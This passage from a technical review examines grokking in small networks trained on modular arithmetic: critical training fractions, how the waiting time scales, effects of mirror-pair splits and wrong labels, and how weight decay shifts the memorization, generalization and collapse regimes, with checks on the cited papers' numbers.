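Weight decay again changed the threshold. With about 8% of the inputs, none of ten networks learned (a·b + c·d) mod 10, but some networks did once Ootani raised the decay. The usual settings, η = 0.003 and λ = 0.01, give a decay time of about 33,000 steps. The longest budget was 1,500 passes through 800 examples in batches of 16, which is 75,000 steps, or little more than two decay times. As in the other sweeps, the failed runs may only have needed more steps.

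### Where the curves for different moduli cross

Besides showing that the change sharpens with the modulus, Bi and colleagues ran a second test for a phase transition, which also locates the threshold. For each modulus and training fraction, they took m, their measure of how concentrated a network's internal activity is, and combined its values from all 50 seeds into one number:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

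The angle brackets denote averages over the 50 seeds. If every network ends with the same m, U is 2/3, and it falls as the values spread out. Physicists use this ratio, known as the Binder cumulant, because fluctuations at a transition point look alike in systems of any size. U then has the same value for all sizes, so the curves of U against temperature, or here training fraction, cross at that point. If the change is gradual, the curves need not share a crossing point.

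In a first sweep, with moduli from 53 to 251, the curves crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. In a second sweep, with moduli up to 397 and fractions one percentage point apart, they crossed at 0.418. The separate estimates from pairs of moduli had a spread of 0.019, down from 0.057 in the first sweep. The crossing did not drift significantly with the modulus in either sweep, which is hard to reconcile with the falling threshold Gromov reported for a different network.

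The shared crossing strengthens the case for a transition but leaves several things open:

- **The type of transition.** At the two largest moduli, U dipped below zero, as it would if networks jumped between two distinct states. Yet the 50 values of m did not split into two groups, which such a jump should produce.
- **The limit of large systems.** The largest modulus is only about 7.5 times the smallest. Bi and colleagues could not extract stable values for the exponents that describe a transition.
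- **The role of time.** Every network had at most 40,000 steps with batches of 512. At 40% of the data, that is about 18,000 passes through the training set for modulus 53, but only about 325 for modulus 397.
- **Other tasks and networks.** In a rougher analysis, the crossings were at 0.41 for addition, 0.43 for multiplication and 0.47 for subtraction, all in a single transformer design.

Networks can also generalize at training fractions below the crossing. Truong and colleagues saw perceptrons generalize on addition modulo 59 with 30% of the data, and the slow transformer of Varma and colleagues needed only 12%. The result does not confirm the 0.4 from the counting argument, because Liu and colleagues studied addition without a modulus and counted a + b and b + a as one example, so their fraction measures something else.

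### How fast the waiting time grows

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability (2024)* argues that grokking happens close to critical points, where two solutions exchange stability and training generally slows down. If so, we should expect a long delay just above the threshold.

Power and colleagues made the classic measurement of this wait on S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, whose table has 14,400 entries. They used seven seeds, raised the limit to 500,000 training steps and recorded the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy. When the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data increased that time by 40% to 50%. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall with less data, so almost all of the increase came from the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

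"1%" could mean one percentage point of the whole table, which is 144 entries, or one hundredth of the training set, which is about 40. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the budget. Going from 30% to 25% would take 18 such reductions, and 18 increases of 40% multiply the time by more than 400. Even a network that generalized after 1,000 training steps at 30% would need over 400,000 at 25%. With percentage points, the same change takes five reductions and multiplies the time by between 5 and 8. The calculations below use percentage points.

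A local exponent makes this comparable with other results. If the time behaves like f^(−γ) over a small range, then

γ = ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(f₁/f₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are the times at the fractions f₁ and f₂. Going from 27.5% to 26.5%, an increase of 40% gives γ = 9.1 and an increase of 50% gives 10.9. An exponent of 10 means that halving the data would multiply the wait by about 1,000, if the exponent stayed the same over such a distance. By contrast, Kataria fitted an exponent of 2.04 to a whole grid of settings, which would mean a factor of only about four.

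### Why one power law cannot reach the threshold

A power law f^(−γ) gives a finite time for every fraction above zero. If there is a critical fraction f_c below which networks never generalize, the time has to grow without limit as f approaches it, and no fixed γ can produce that. A simple formula that does is

T = A·(f − f_c)^(−ν)

where A and ν are constants. Its local exponent is νf/(f − f_c), which changes along the curve. With f_c = 0.2 and ν = 2, for example, it is 3 at a fraction of 0.6, 6 at 0.3, 10 at 0.25 and 42 at 0.21. A small exponent from a whole grid and a large one near the threshold could therefore come from the same curve.

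*Grokking in Linear Estimators (2023)* derives this kind of growth for a linear model, as an approximation for long training times. In this model, the threshold is where the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions. The delay grows as one over the squared distance from the threshold, times a slowly growing logarithm, so halving the distance makes the delay more than four times as long.

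For networks on arithmetic tasks, the shape of the curve relating grokking time to training-set size is less certain. Power and colleagues describe grokking time as growing exponentially as the training set shrinks, and *Predator-Prey Model (2025)* attributes the same relationship to earlier work. Varma and colleagues read the S₅ curve as steeper than exponential.

Two runs on addition modulo 113 give a rough check over a wider range. Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalized after about 10,000 steps with 30% of the data, while Varma and colleagues' run took 18 million steps with 12%. The time grew by a factor of 1,800 as the training fraction fell by 18 percentage points, or about 52% for each point, which is close to the rate for S₅. But these are single runs, and Varma and colleagues chose theirs because it behaved unusually, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

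The choice of curve affects whether there is a threshold. An exponential, like a power law, gives a finite waiting time at every training fraction above zero. If such a curve held down to the smallest fractions, there would be no critical fraction, and networks that failed to generalize would only have needed more training. Ungrokking is evidence against this, at least with weight decay. When networks that had already generalized were trained further on small training sets, they lost the ability to generalize.

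*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens (2023)* fits a power law plus a constant:

T = a·r^(−γ) + b

Here r is the amount of training data, apparently in percent. For modular addition, the fit gives γ = 7.73 and b = 1,443, so the time falls from about 5,600 at 30% of the data to about 1,460 at 60%, after which more data hardly helps. For multiplication in S₅, γ is only 1.18, far below the 9 to 11 from Power and colleagues' measurement on the same group. Their measurement covers a narrow range near the threshold, whereas the fit covers all fractions above a minimum. Differences in the training set-up may also contribute. An exponent for the training fraction is therefore hard to interpret without the range of fractions it describes.

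### A waiting time from the same relations

Liu and colleagues also used the relations between embeddings to predict the waiting time in their toy model. They replaced the real training error by a simpler quantity, the average squared amount by which the embeddings violate the relations in the training set. Gradient descent on this quantity is linear, so any arrangement of the points breaks down into independent patterns, each of which shrinks at its own rate:

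pattern i at time t = (pattern i at the start) × e^(−λᵢt)

The rates λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the relations, sorted from smallest to largest. They have nothing to do with the weight decay λ. The first two are always zero, because shifting or stretching the line violates no relation. The third, λ₃, belongs to the slowest pattern that has to disappear before the points are evenly spaced, and it sets the waiting time:

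T ~ 1/(λ₃η)

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings. If λ₃ were 0.1 and η = 0.001, this would be 10,000 steps. In the example that Liu and colleagues show, the embeddings took about three times 1/(λ₃η) to line up.

The same eigenvalue also gives the threshold. If the training set has too few independent relations, a third kind of change violates none of them, λ₃ is zero, and the predicted time is infinite. λ₃ is zero for most random training sets below a fraction of about 0.4. Above that fraction, λ₃ grows on average with the amount of data, so the wait gets shorter. Two training sets of the same size can have different values of λ₃, so the theory also predicts that the wait depends on which examples are chosen.

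The trained networks followed the predicted trend but not the exact times, as might be expected because the theory leaves out the decoder. With ten numbers, there is also no gradual divergence for any single training set, because there are finitely many possible sets and λ₃ is therefore either zero or at least some smallest positive value. A smooth curve that climbs toward the threshold appears only in averages over many sets.

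Truong and colleagues varied the amount of training data for a perceptron learning addition modulo 59. At training fractions from 0.30 to 0.65, the overall size of the weights when the network generalized hardly changed, staying between 54.8 and 56.4.

### What a larger budget buys

The waiting time grows so steeply as the training fraction shrinks that longer training moves the border along this axis only slightly. If each percentage point of data removed lengthens the wait by 40% to 50%, training ten times as long lowers the smallest workable fraction by only about six points. A border found at 30% with 100,000 steps would move to about 24% with a million. The border can move much further along the axes of learning rate and weight decay. According to Pracher and colleagues' theory for weak weight decay, a network trained ten times as long can generalize at a tenth of the learning rate.

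## Which examples are in the training set

The training fraction fully describes a training set only if researchers choose the examples at random and give each one its correct answer, as they do in most studies. When they chose the examples by another rule or made some answers wrong, networks at the same training fraction could end up in a different regime.

### Keeping a + b and b + a together

Addition gives the same answer in either order, so most entries in an addition table have a mirror image, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3). For about half of these pairs, a random split into halves puts one ordering in the training set and the other in the held-out set. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* tests a symmetric split, which always keeps both orderings in the same set. The two-layer transformer, optimizer, task (addition modulo 97) and number of training examples (half the table)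 were the same for both splits. The transformer grokked with a random split, but with the symmetric split, held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten runs, each with a different seed and split.

The two kinds of training set are equally large, but the symmetric one covers fewer distinct sums if order doesn't count. Under a random split, both orderings of a sum land in the held-out set with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so the network trains on at least one ordering of about 75% of the sums. Under the symmetric split it trains on both orderings or neither, and the coverage is only 50%. For a random training set of any size, the coverage is about

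1 − (1 − f)²

which is 51% at f = 0.3. By this measure, the symmetric half of the table is worth about as much as a random 30%.

To find out where grokking returns, the authors varied the share of mirror pairs that stay together. In a separate series, they varied the size of a random training set:

| Training set | Coverage | Complete grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Half the table, all mirror pairs together | 50.0% | no |
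| Half the table, 70% together | 64.8% | no |
| Half the table, 60% together | 68.0% | yes |
| Random 40% of the table | 63.7% | no |
| Random 45% of the table | 69.5% | yes |
| Random 50% of the table | 74.7% | yes |

The main text describes grokking as returning gradually as the share of undivided pairs falls toward 70%, but according to the appendix the first clear case was at 60%. In both series the change happened at a coverage between about 64% and 70%. (Direct counting gives a coverage of about 70% for the 60% split, slightly more than the listed 68.0%, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

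These networks were trained for 150,000 steps without weight decay, while the learning rate fell from 0.001 to 0.0001. Without weight decay, generalization can take much longer than that, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run. So the ten failed runs show that the symmetric split delays generalization past 150,000 steps, but the networks might still have generalized with more training.

### Is it the number of distinct sums that counts?

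Salah and Yevick (2024) had earlier changed the symmetry of the data in another way. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, they deleted one ordering of every mirror pair from the entire table for modulus 53. A perceptron trained on half of the remaining examples reached only 85% held-out accuracy, but one trained on 80% of them generalized. Because the deletion also made the dataset smaller, they repeated the test with modulus 75, which restored the original number of examples. Held-out accuracy rose substantially but stayed below 100%.

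*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) reports the opposite change, in which the network also trains on swapped versions of its training examples. The swapped pairs cut the grokking time from 32,839 steps to 7,419 with 5,000 examples of modular multiplication, but doubled it from 15,359 to 31,699 with 4,000 examples of addition. The paper lists a spread of zero for these figures, so each probably comes from a single run. Swapped pairs add no new sums, so they shouldn't help if coverage were all that mattered.

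In October 2026, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan made a more direct comparison in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained one-block transformers on addition modulo 61, with weight decay and an optimizer that takes steps of fixed length. One group trained on a symmetric split with 55% of the table, and the other on a random split with 33%. Both training sets contain about 1,040 distinct sums, although the first has 2,046 examples and the second has 1,227.

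All ten networks with the symmetric split reached a held-out accuracy of about 99%, so networks can generalize even when mirror pairs are kept together. On sums with neither ordering in the training set, accuracy began to rise at nearly the same time under both splits, passing 10% after about 1,900 steps with the symmetric split and 1,800 with the random one. After that, networks with the symmetric split improved more slowly, taking 7,600 steps to reach 90%, compared with 5,400 for the random split. The number of distinct sums therefore seems to determine when generalization starts, but not how long it takes to finish. In one further run, a network trained on a symmetric split with 33% of the table, or 622 distinct sums, did not generalize within 15,000 steps.

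There is still no coverage threshold that holds across experiments. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks generalized at a coverage of 55%, below the 64.8% at which the networks without weight decay had failed. At modulus 113, their networks generalized from a random 20% of the table, which covers only 36% of the sums. The coverage a network needs appears to depend on the modulus and the training method, as the critical training fraction does.

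The mirror pairs also affect how to read a held-out accuracy curve. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that a normally trained network did not treat a + b and b + a alike, even on its training data, until it grokked. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that networks can use the symmetry much earlier. Of ten networks trained on a random 33% of the table at modulus 61, eight had reached 90% accuracy by step 520 on held-out examples whose mirror image was in the training set. At modulus 113, when the network first fitted its training data, it got 28% of such examples right and 0.06% of the other held-out examples. If the training set is a random half of the table, it contains the mirror image of about half of the held-out examples, so held-out accuracy could approach 50% before the network can add any pair it has not seen in either order.

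### Maps for a growing dataset

The second experiment in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* examines how the whole map of learning rate and weight decay changes as the dataset grows. The task is x^y, which has no mirror symmetry, and half of the examples are for training. The authors built two families of datasets, each in seven sizes from 97 to 1,997:

- **Nested datasets.** They computed x^y modulo 1,997 and kept only the entries with both x and y below n. Every dataset contains all the examples of the smaller ones, and the modulus never changes.
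- **Changing modulus.** They used the full table of x^y modulo m for each m. Here the answers change along with the size, so a larger dataset does not contain the smaller ones.

In both families, memorization cells became rarer and eventually vanished as the dataset grew, while comprehension cells appeared and became more common. Confusion was also widespread on the larger nested datasets. Between memorization and comprehension, the nested maps had no grokking cells at any size, but the maps with a changing modulus did, mainly at intermediate sizes.

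A third family shows that nesting itself does not prevent grokking. With the modulus fixed at 997 instead of 1,997, grokking cells appeared at n = 197, 397 and 597. The number of training examples per possible answer doesn't explain the difference. The map for n = 197 with modulus 997 has grokking cells at about 19 examples per answer, while the map for n = 297 with modulus 1,997 has none, despite having about 22.

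### The account based on low-loss regions

One explanation for these maps is the overlap between two regions of weights, one with low loss on the training examples and the other with low loss on the held-out examples. Both regions depend on the network and the data, but not on the optimizer. A network that generalizes has to end up in the overlap.

The four regimes then correspond to four routes. In comprehension, the network enters the overlap directly. In grokking, it first enters the part of the training region outside the overlap and reaches the overlap later. In memorization, it enters that same part but never reaches the overlap. In confusion, it never reaches the training region. A network can keep moving after it reaches 100% training accuracy because its training error is still above zero. In the standard run on addition, the training error fell further, from about 0.002 to 0.0002,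 while held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 99%.

Each additional example constrains the weights further, so both regions should shrink as the dataset grows. The paper argues that the parts outside the overlap shrink most, so fewer weight settings let a network memorize without generalizing. Memorization and grokking should then disappear from the phase diagram, leaving comprehension and confusion.

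Grokking also requires enough data to learn the task. For the nested datasets with modulus 1,997, the authors propose that the regions came to coincide before the data were sufficient. They explain the grokking cells at modulus 997 by arguing that a smaller modulus makes the task easier, so the data should become sufficient sooner. This explanation is hard to test because they did not measure the information in the data, the complexity of the task or the capacity of the network. If grokking cells had appeared at modulus 1,997, they could have explained those too, by assuming that the two thresholds came in the opposite order.

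The researchers could not measure the size of the regions either. They did find paths of low error between independently trained networks, which suggests that the region for the full dataset is connected. They also tried to push networks out of the overlap by lowering the error on one half of the data while raising it on the other. At n = 97 this worked, with training accuracy near 100% and held-out accuracy near zero. At n = 1,997 both accuracies were near zero, which the researchers acknowledge might only mean that the network had become hard to train.

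The number of cells in each regime is indirect evidence too, and it depends on how the authors made the maps:

- **The grid.** Each full map has 121 cells. Additional maps with a narrower range of weight decays showed more comprehension cells, so the counts depend on the range.
- **Cells without a run.** If two successive weight decays led to confusion, the authors marked all stronger ones at that learning rate as confusion without training them.
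- **The budget.** The appendix states that harder tasks received more steps, but its formula gives them fewer. At n = 97, the network made 150,000 passes through the data with one step each. At n = 1,997, it made 2,000 passes of 31 steps, or 62,000 steps in total. Some of the confusion cells on the largest datasets may be networks that were still learning.

There is also a simpler reason for memorization to disappear. The network has roughly 900,000 parameters, while the largest training set has almost two million examples, so memorizing it would mean storing more than two arbitrary answers per parameter. This explanation agrees with the paper's broader claim that memorization and grokking occur when a network is large relative to its data, but it assumes nothing about how two regions overlap.

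### Wrong labels

The training examples so far all had correct answers. In *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues replaced a share ξ of the training answers with random ones and mapped the result against ξ and the training fraction. The random answers follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. For addition modulo 97, each map covers 17 training fractions from 0.1 to 0.9 and 19 values of ξ from 0 to 90%. The main network was a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden units and a squaring activation function, trained for at most 2,000 steps.

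Held-out answers were always correct. The phases depend on the accuracies at the end of training, with the training curve needed only to tell forgetting from confusion:

| Phase | Held-out accuracy | Training accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | generalizes and memorizes the wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | below 90%, but at least 105% − ξ | generalizes and memorizes some of them |
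| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 105% − ξ | generalizes and ignores them |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% | memorizes without generalizing |
| Forgetting | below 90% | below 90% | generalizes, then loses the ability |
| Confusion | below 90% | below 90% | never does well on either set |

"Inversion" means that held-out accuracy is higher than training accuracy, which is unusual. If 35% of the training labels are wrong and the network ignores all of them, it answers every training example correctly, but its training accuracy is only about 65%. The cut-off for full inversion is then 70%, which leaves some room for chance.

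The cut-offs separate the three generalizing phases only if more than 15% of the labels are wrong. When 10% are wrong, a network that fits none of the wrong labels has a training accuracy of about 90% and meets the definitions of both coexistence and full inversion. No network can meet the definition of partial inversion at that level. The maps also don't distinguish comprehension from grokking, because the rule doesn't depend on how long a network took to generalize.

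### How regularization moves the borders

The perceptron could generalize without any regularization, even with a sizable share of wrong labels. More training data made it more robust, since a larger training set with the same ξ contains more correct examples. The network memorized when it had few training examples, many wrong labels or both. Partial inversion also occurred without regularization, but only with plenty of training data.

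Weight decay moved the border between memorization and coexistence toward smaller training fractions and created a region of full inversion. With half the table used for training and 35% wrong labels, the network was in coexistence at λ = 0, partial inversion at λ = 5 and full inversion at λ = 15. At λ = 20 it was in the forgetting phase, where it first generalized while ignoring the wrong labels, but its weights kept shrinking until training and test accuracy both fell to chance. The learning rate was 0.01, so the decay time at λ = 20 was only five steps. Doshi and colleagues saw forgetting only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam and activation functions that, like squaring, have no linear term.

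Dropout also enlarged the inversion phases. Very strong dropout led to confusion, because networks that failed to generalize also had too few active neurons to memorize the wrong labels.

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's output using its average and spread over the current batch, then multiplies the result by a trainable factor. It also favoured inversion, though part of the effect came from the small batches in these runs. Smaller batches strengthened inversion even without normalization.

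Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from a network in the coexistence phase to see how it could have both abilities. The neurons whose weights followed a regular wave across the numbers 0 to 96 implemented the general rule. When the least wave-like neurons were removed, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels, but held-out accuracy stayed high. When removal started with the most wave-like neurons, held-out accuracy fell while the network still reproduced the wrong labels. Weight decay and dropout turned memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Batch normalization left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output.

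The effect of weight decay carried over to other networks better than those of dropout and batch normalization. One-layer transformers and three-layer perceptrons needed weight decay to reach full inversion. Dropout mostly enlarged the confusion phase in the transformers, and batch normalization produced only coexistence in the three-layer perceptrons.

The main maps use squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classification, the perceptron needed much more regularization, and inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decays before confusion set in.

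Later experiments with cross-entropy show the same sequence. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on 80% of an addition table with 10% wrong labels. They tracked accuracy separately on the correct and the wrong labels, which avoids the problem with the cut-offs. Without weight decay, the network memorized the whole training set and got none of the held-out examples right. At λ = 0.0001 it generalized and also memorized the wrong labels, at 0.0005 it generalized without memorizing them, and at 0.001 it failed to converge.

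### Networks that hide the rule

A network in the memorization phase may have learned more than its answers show. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer perceptrons on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. After training, they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. This made held-out accuracy nearly perfect even with 80% wrong labels, when the correct training examples made up only 10% of the table. This filter requires knowing that the solution is periodic. A method that didn't use this knowledge, and only divided the neurons into two groups, improved generalization less.

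*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar recovery by a different method. The authors took networks trained with heavy label noise, extracted the positions of the waves in their weights, and used those positions to build idealized networks. The trained networks had an accuracy of 0.40%, and the idealized ones reached 95.8%.

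## Weight decay: too little, enough and too much

With very little weight decay λ, networks usually memorize the training data and still have not generalized when the training budget runs out. With more, they generalize after a delay that shrinks as λ grows, so grokking can turn into comprehension. With too much, they cannot fit even the training data. The published values of λ at which these changes happen differ by a factor of ten or more, even between studies that use the same optimizer on similar tasks.

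### Why the outcomes come in this order

Verma compares three kinds of solution: one that memorizes (M), one that generalizes (G) and a collapsed one (C), which has the smallest weights and the largest error. Each has a training error ℓ and a size ω, which measures how large its weights are. Weight decay favours the solution with the lowest total

J = ℓ + λω

Suppose that M has the largest weights and fits the training data at least as well as G. Then G beats M once λ exceeds

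λ_MG = (ℓ_G − ℓ_M) / (ω_M − ω_G)

and C beats G once λ exceeds

λ_GC = (ℓ_C − ℓ_G) / (ω_G − ω_C)

As an invented example, suppose M, G and C have errors of 0, 0.01 and 4.57 and sizes of 10, 5 and 0. (An error of 4.57 is the cross-entropy of guessing uniformly among 97 answers.) The generalizing solution then has the lowest sum of error and λ times size when λ is between 0.002 and about 0.91.

If G fits the training data exactly as well as M, the lower border is at zero, and any amount of decay favours generalizing. Varma and colleagues reached the same conclusion for training sets above the critical size. But the comparison only shows which solution is best, and training may take a very long time to reach it. AdamW also doesn't minimize J exactly, because it applies the decay separately from the gradient. The argument therefore explains the order of the regimes better than it predicts their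 borders.

### The early prediction: time proportional to 1/λ

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, predicted how long the wait should be. Their argument uses the weight norm w, which is the length of the vector of all the network's weights. They proposed that solutions that generalize lie near a certain norm w_c, while solutions that only fit the training data exist at any larger norm. A network with a norm w₀ above w_c quickly finds one of these memorizing solutions. The training error then has almost no slope left, so only weight decay still moves the network. The norm then shrinks exponentially with the decay time 1/(ηλ), and it reaches w_c after

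t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

If the norm has to halve, this takes 0.69 decay times, or about 690 steps for λ = 1 and 6,900 for λ = 0.1 at η = 0.001. The time to fit the training data should hardly depend on λ.

The first test used a small network trained to imitate another network's outputs, starting from weights twice the usual size. For weight decay λ between 0.03 and 1, the number of steps to 95% training accuracy stayed the same, while the number to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ. A one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table followed the same relation over roughly two orders of magnitude. The relation held for each seed, though some seeds were consistently slower than others. On MNIST it held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1. With less decay, networks generalized sooner than predicted, perhaps because training itself has a mild regularizing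 effect. Very strong decay disrupted training.

Later measurements on arithmetic agree with the predicted 1/λ scaling. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the grokking delay of one-layer transformers at modulus 53 was proportional to λ^(−1.02), with 12 seeds per setting. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* derives the 1/λ scaling from a similar explanation, in which the squared norm of the weights shrinks exponentially until it crosses a threshold.

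The evidence for a fixed norm w_c is weaker. Truong and colleagues recorded the norm of perceptrons at the moment they generalized and found about 63 for λ = 0.3, 55 for λ = 1 and 49 for λ = 3. The norm therefore falls further before generalization when decay is stronger, so the time to generalize should shrink a little more slowly than 1/λ. When they held the norm at other values throughout training, the networks still generalized in nearly all cases, though earlier or later. So w_c seems to be the norm that a network whose norm is free to change happens to have when it generalizes.

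### Verma's sweep of 210 runs

Verma trained four-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and about 820,000 parameters on addition modulo 97. Each was trained on half of the addition table in batches of 512, using AdamW with learning rate η = 0.001. The 210 runs covered 13 values of weight decay λ, with 10 to 30 seeds for each. Hardly any networks generalized at the weakest decays, but nearly all did at values of about λ = 0.1 and above.

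To locate the change, Verma fitted a logistic curve to the grok rate as a function of log λ, which is the same as

P(λ) = 1 / (1 + (λ_c/λ)^k)

Here λ_c is the decay at which half of the runs generalize, and k sets how steeply the rate rises. The fit gave λ_c = 0.0158, with a 95% interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Verma obtained the interval by resampling the runs and repeating the fit 1,500 times, so it reflects the limited number of runs but not the effect of a longer training budget.

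Above the threshold, the grokking time fell as weight decay increased, from 1,090 epochs (roughly 10,000 steps) at λ = 0.1 to 83 epochs (roughly 800 steps) at λ = 2. At λ = 10 the network collapsed, and all its attention heads ended up with identical patterns. Verma identified this regime by the attention patterns rather than by training accuracy, but it corresponds to the confusion phase if the network also failed to fit its training data.

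Some networks stopped generalizing long after they had started. Verma trained five networks at each of four weight decays for 20,000 epochs. At the end, all five still generalized at λ = 0.1, four at λ = 0.5, three at λ = 1 and four at λ = 2. In one run at λ = 1, held-out accuracy fell to 46%. With only five networks per setting, these differences could easily be chance, so they don't show that stronger decay was responsible. But because networks can stop generalizing, a phase diagram coloured by final accuracy can show less generalization after longer training.

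### What the fitted exponent measures

For the 140 runs that generalized, Verma also fitted a power law in the distance from the threshold:

T_grok ∝ (λ − λ_c)^(−ν)

The fitted exponent was ν = 0.757, with a 95% interval from 0.725 to 0.799. This interval is too narrow because Verma held the threshold λ_c at 0.0158 in every refit, even though λ_c is uncertain. For a run at λ = 0.02, the distance λ − λ_c is 0.0042 with the fitted threshold and 0.0091 with the lower end of its interval. With the upper end, the distance is zero and the formula breaks down. Runs at λ = 0.1 are much less sensitive, with distances between 0.080 and 0.089. Still, an exponent calculated from only the times at λ = 0.1 and λ = 2 falls from 0.83 to 0.80 as λ_c rises through its interval, and including runs closer to the threshold would make the exponent less certain. Verma acknowledges the problem and leaves a joint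 fit of ν and λ_c to later work.

Without any threshold, the average slope between the two end points is

ln(1,090/83) / ln(2/0.1) = 2.575/2.996 ≈ 0.86

so twenty times as much decay made the networks about 13 times faster. The *Omnigrok* prediction would be a slope of 1. The shortfall doesn't have to count against it, because T_grok includes the time needed to fit the training data, which depends little on λ. A constant 30 epochs plus 106/λ passes exactly through both end points.

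Two points are too few to choose between these formulas, but the formulas' predictions differ sharply near the threshold. At λ = 0.0158, the power law with a threshold predicts an infinite wait, while 30 + 106/λ predicts about 6,700 epochs.

### Ootani's sweep on a very small network

Ootani tested four decays on the transformer with 11,856 parameters, again counting a run as a success at 70% held-out accuracy. The task was addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 possible pairs for training:

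| λ | Successful runs | Mean best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

The paper reports ten seeds for each value, but ten seeds cannot produce a success rate of 27%. That figure matches a separate experiment at the same setting, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded. Two successes out of ten at λ = 0.01 are compatible with that rate, so the sweep gives no evidence that λ = 0.01 had an effect.

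The training budget explains why. At λ = 0.01 the decay time is about 33,000 steps, while 1,500 passes through 80 examples in batches of 16 take only 7,500 steps. In that time, decay alone would shrink the weights by about 20%. At λ = 0.1 the same budget covers more than two decay times.

The 2% accuracy at λ = 1 is well below the 10% expected from guessing. A network that always gave the most common training answer would score about this badly, because each of the ten answers belongs to exactly ten pairs, so the most common answer in the training set is the rarest among the 20 held-out pairs. The low score therefore looks like a collapse, as in Verma's runs at λ = 10, but at a tenth of the weight decay.

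### A narrow range for one network and a wide one for another

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, reported a narrow range of useful decays, with failure on both sides. They trained two networks on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, using the whole training set at every step. One was a four-layer perceptron trained by gradient descent with momentum at η = 0.03, the other a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW at η = 0.001. The budget was 400,000 steps, with three seeds for each decay:

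| Network | λ | Generalized | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none |
| Perceptron | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| Perceptron | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| Perceptron | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| Perceptron | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| Perceptron | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 each | did not fit the training data |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | none |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
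| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

The range is narrow for the perceptron, which generalized in all three runs only between λ = 0.0001 and 0.001. The fastest setting is close to the upper limit, and doubling its weight decay stopped the network from fitting its training data. Manir and Rupa judged these failures after 60,000 steps instead of 400,000, but that was probably long enough, since the same perceptron fitted its training data by step 2,000 at λ = 0.0005. The limit is specific to this set-up, however. A two-layer perceptron with half the width and a learning rate of 0.01 generalized in four of five runs at λ = 0.002.

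The transformer generalized in every run from λ = 0.1 to λ = 5, and the sweep did not find a decay too large for generalization. The text calls λ = 1 necessary for reliable grokking with AdamW, but the table shows that λ = 0.1 and 0.5 also worked every time. The text also names λ = 5 as the best value, based on three seeds, but with five seeds the mean delay was 50,800 steps, the same as the five-seed mean reported for λ = 1. There is therefore good evidence that raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 shortened the delay, but little evidence that raising it further helped.

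The best decay for the transformer is nominally 5,000 times that for the perceptron, but most of this gap comes from the optimizers. The perceptron's learning rate was 30 times higher. If its decay was coupled to the gradient, as is usual for gradient descent, momentum also made the decay act ten times faster, according to Kim's analysis. Correcting for both differences would leave a factor of about 17.

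### What sets the upper limit

*Omnigrok* already warned that too much decay drives all the weights to zero. Pracher and colleagues offer a more detailed account, in which generalization fails first and fitting fails at still stronger decay. They follow a quantity Λ, which measures how easily training can change the network's output in one direction that the task requires. The error that remains after fitting makes Λ grow, while weight decay shrinks it. In a simplified model the two balance at

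Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay)

where y is the size of the correct output in that direction, a is the strength with which the remaining error drives the growth, and λ is the weight decay in rescaled units. The balance point falls as λ increases.

Held-out answers become correct once Λ passes some level Λ_g. If Λ* is below that level, the network never generalizes. Setting the two equal gives the critical decay:

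λ_crit = (ay − Λ_g²) / (2Λ_g)

With ay = 1 and Λ_g = 0.5, for example, the critical decay is 0.75. The training budget doesn't appear in this formula, so longer training would not change the critical value. Just below that value, Λ still reaches the required level but approaches it slowly, so the strongest decay that works need not be the one that gets there fastest.

Because the model follows a single direction and treats a as constant, it predicts the shape of the map better than the actual values of λ. Pracher and colleagues found the predicted arrangement of regimes on their grid of 7,560 perceptrons. The experiments of Truong and colleagues also hint at such a limit. At their smallest modulus, 31, a perceptron held 15% below its usual norm memorized the training set but did not generalize within the budget, which suggests that the general solution needs weights of a certain minimum size.

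### One value of λ, several verdicts

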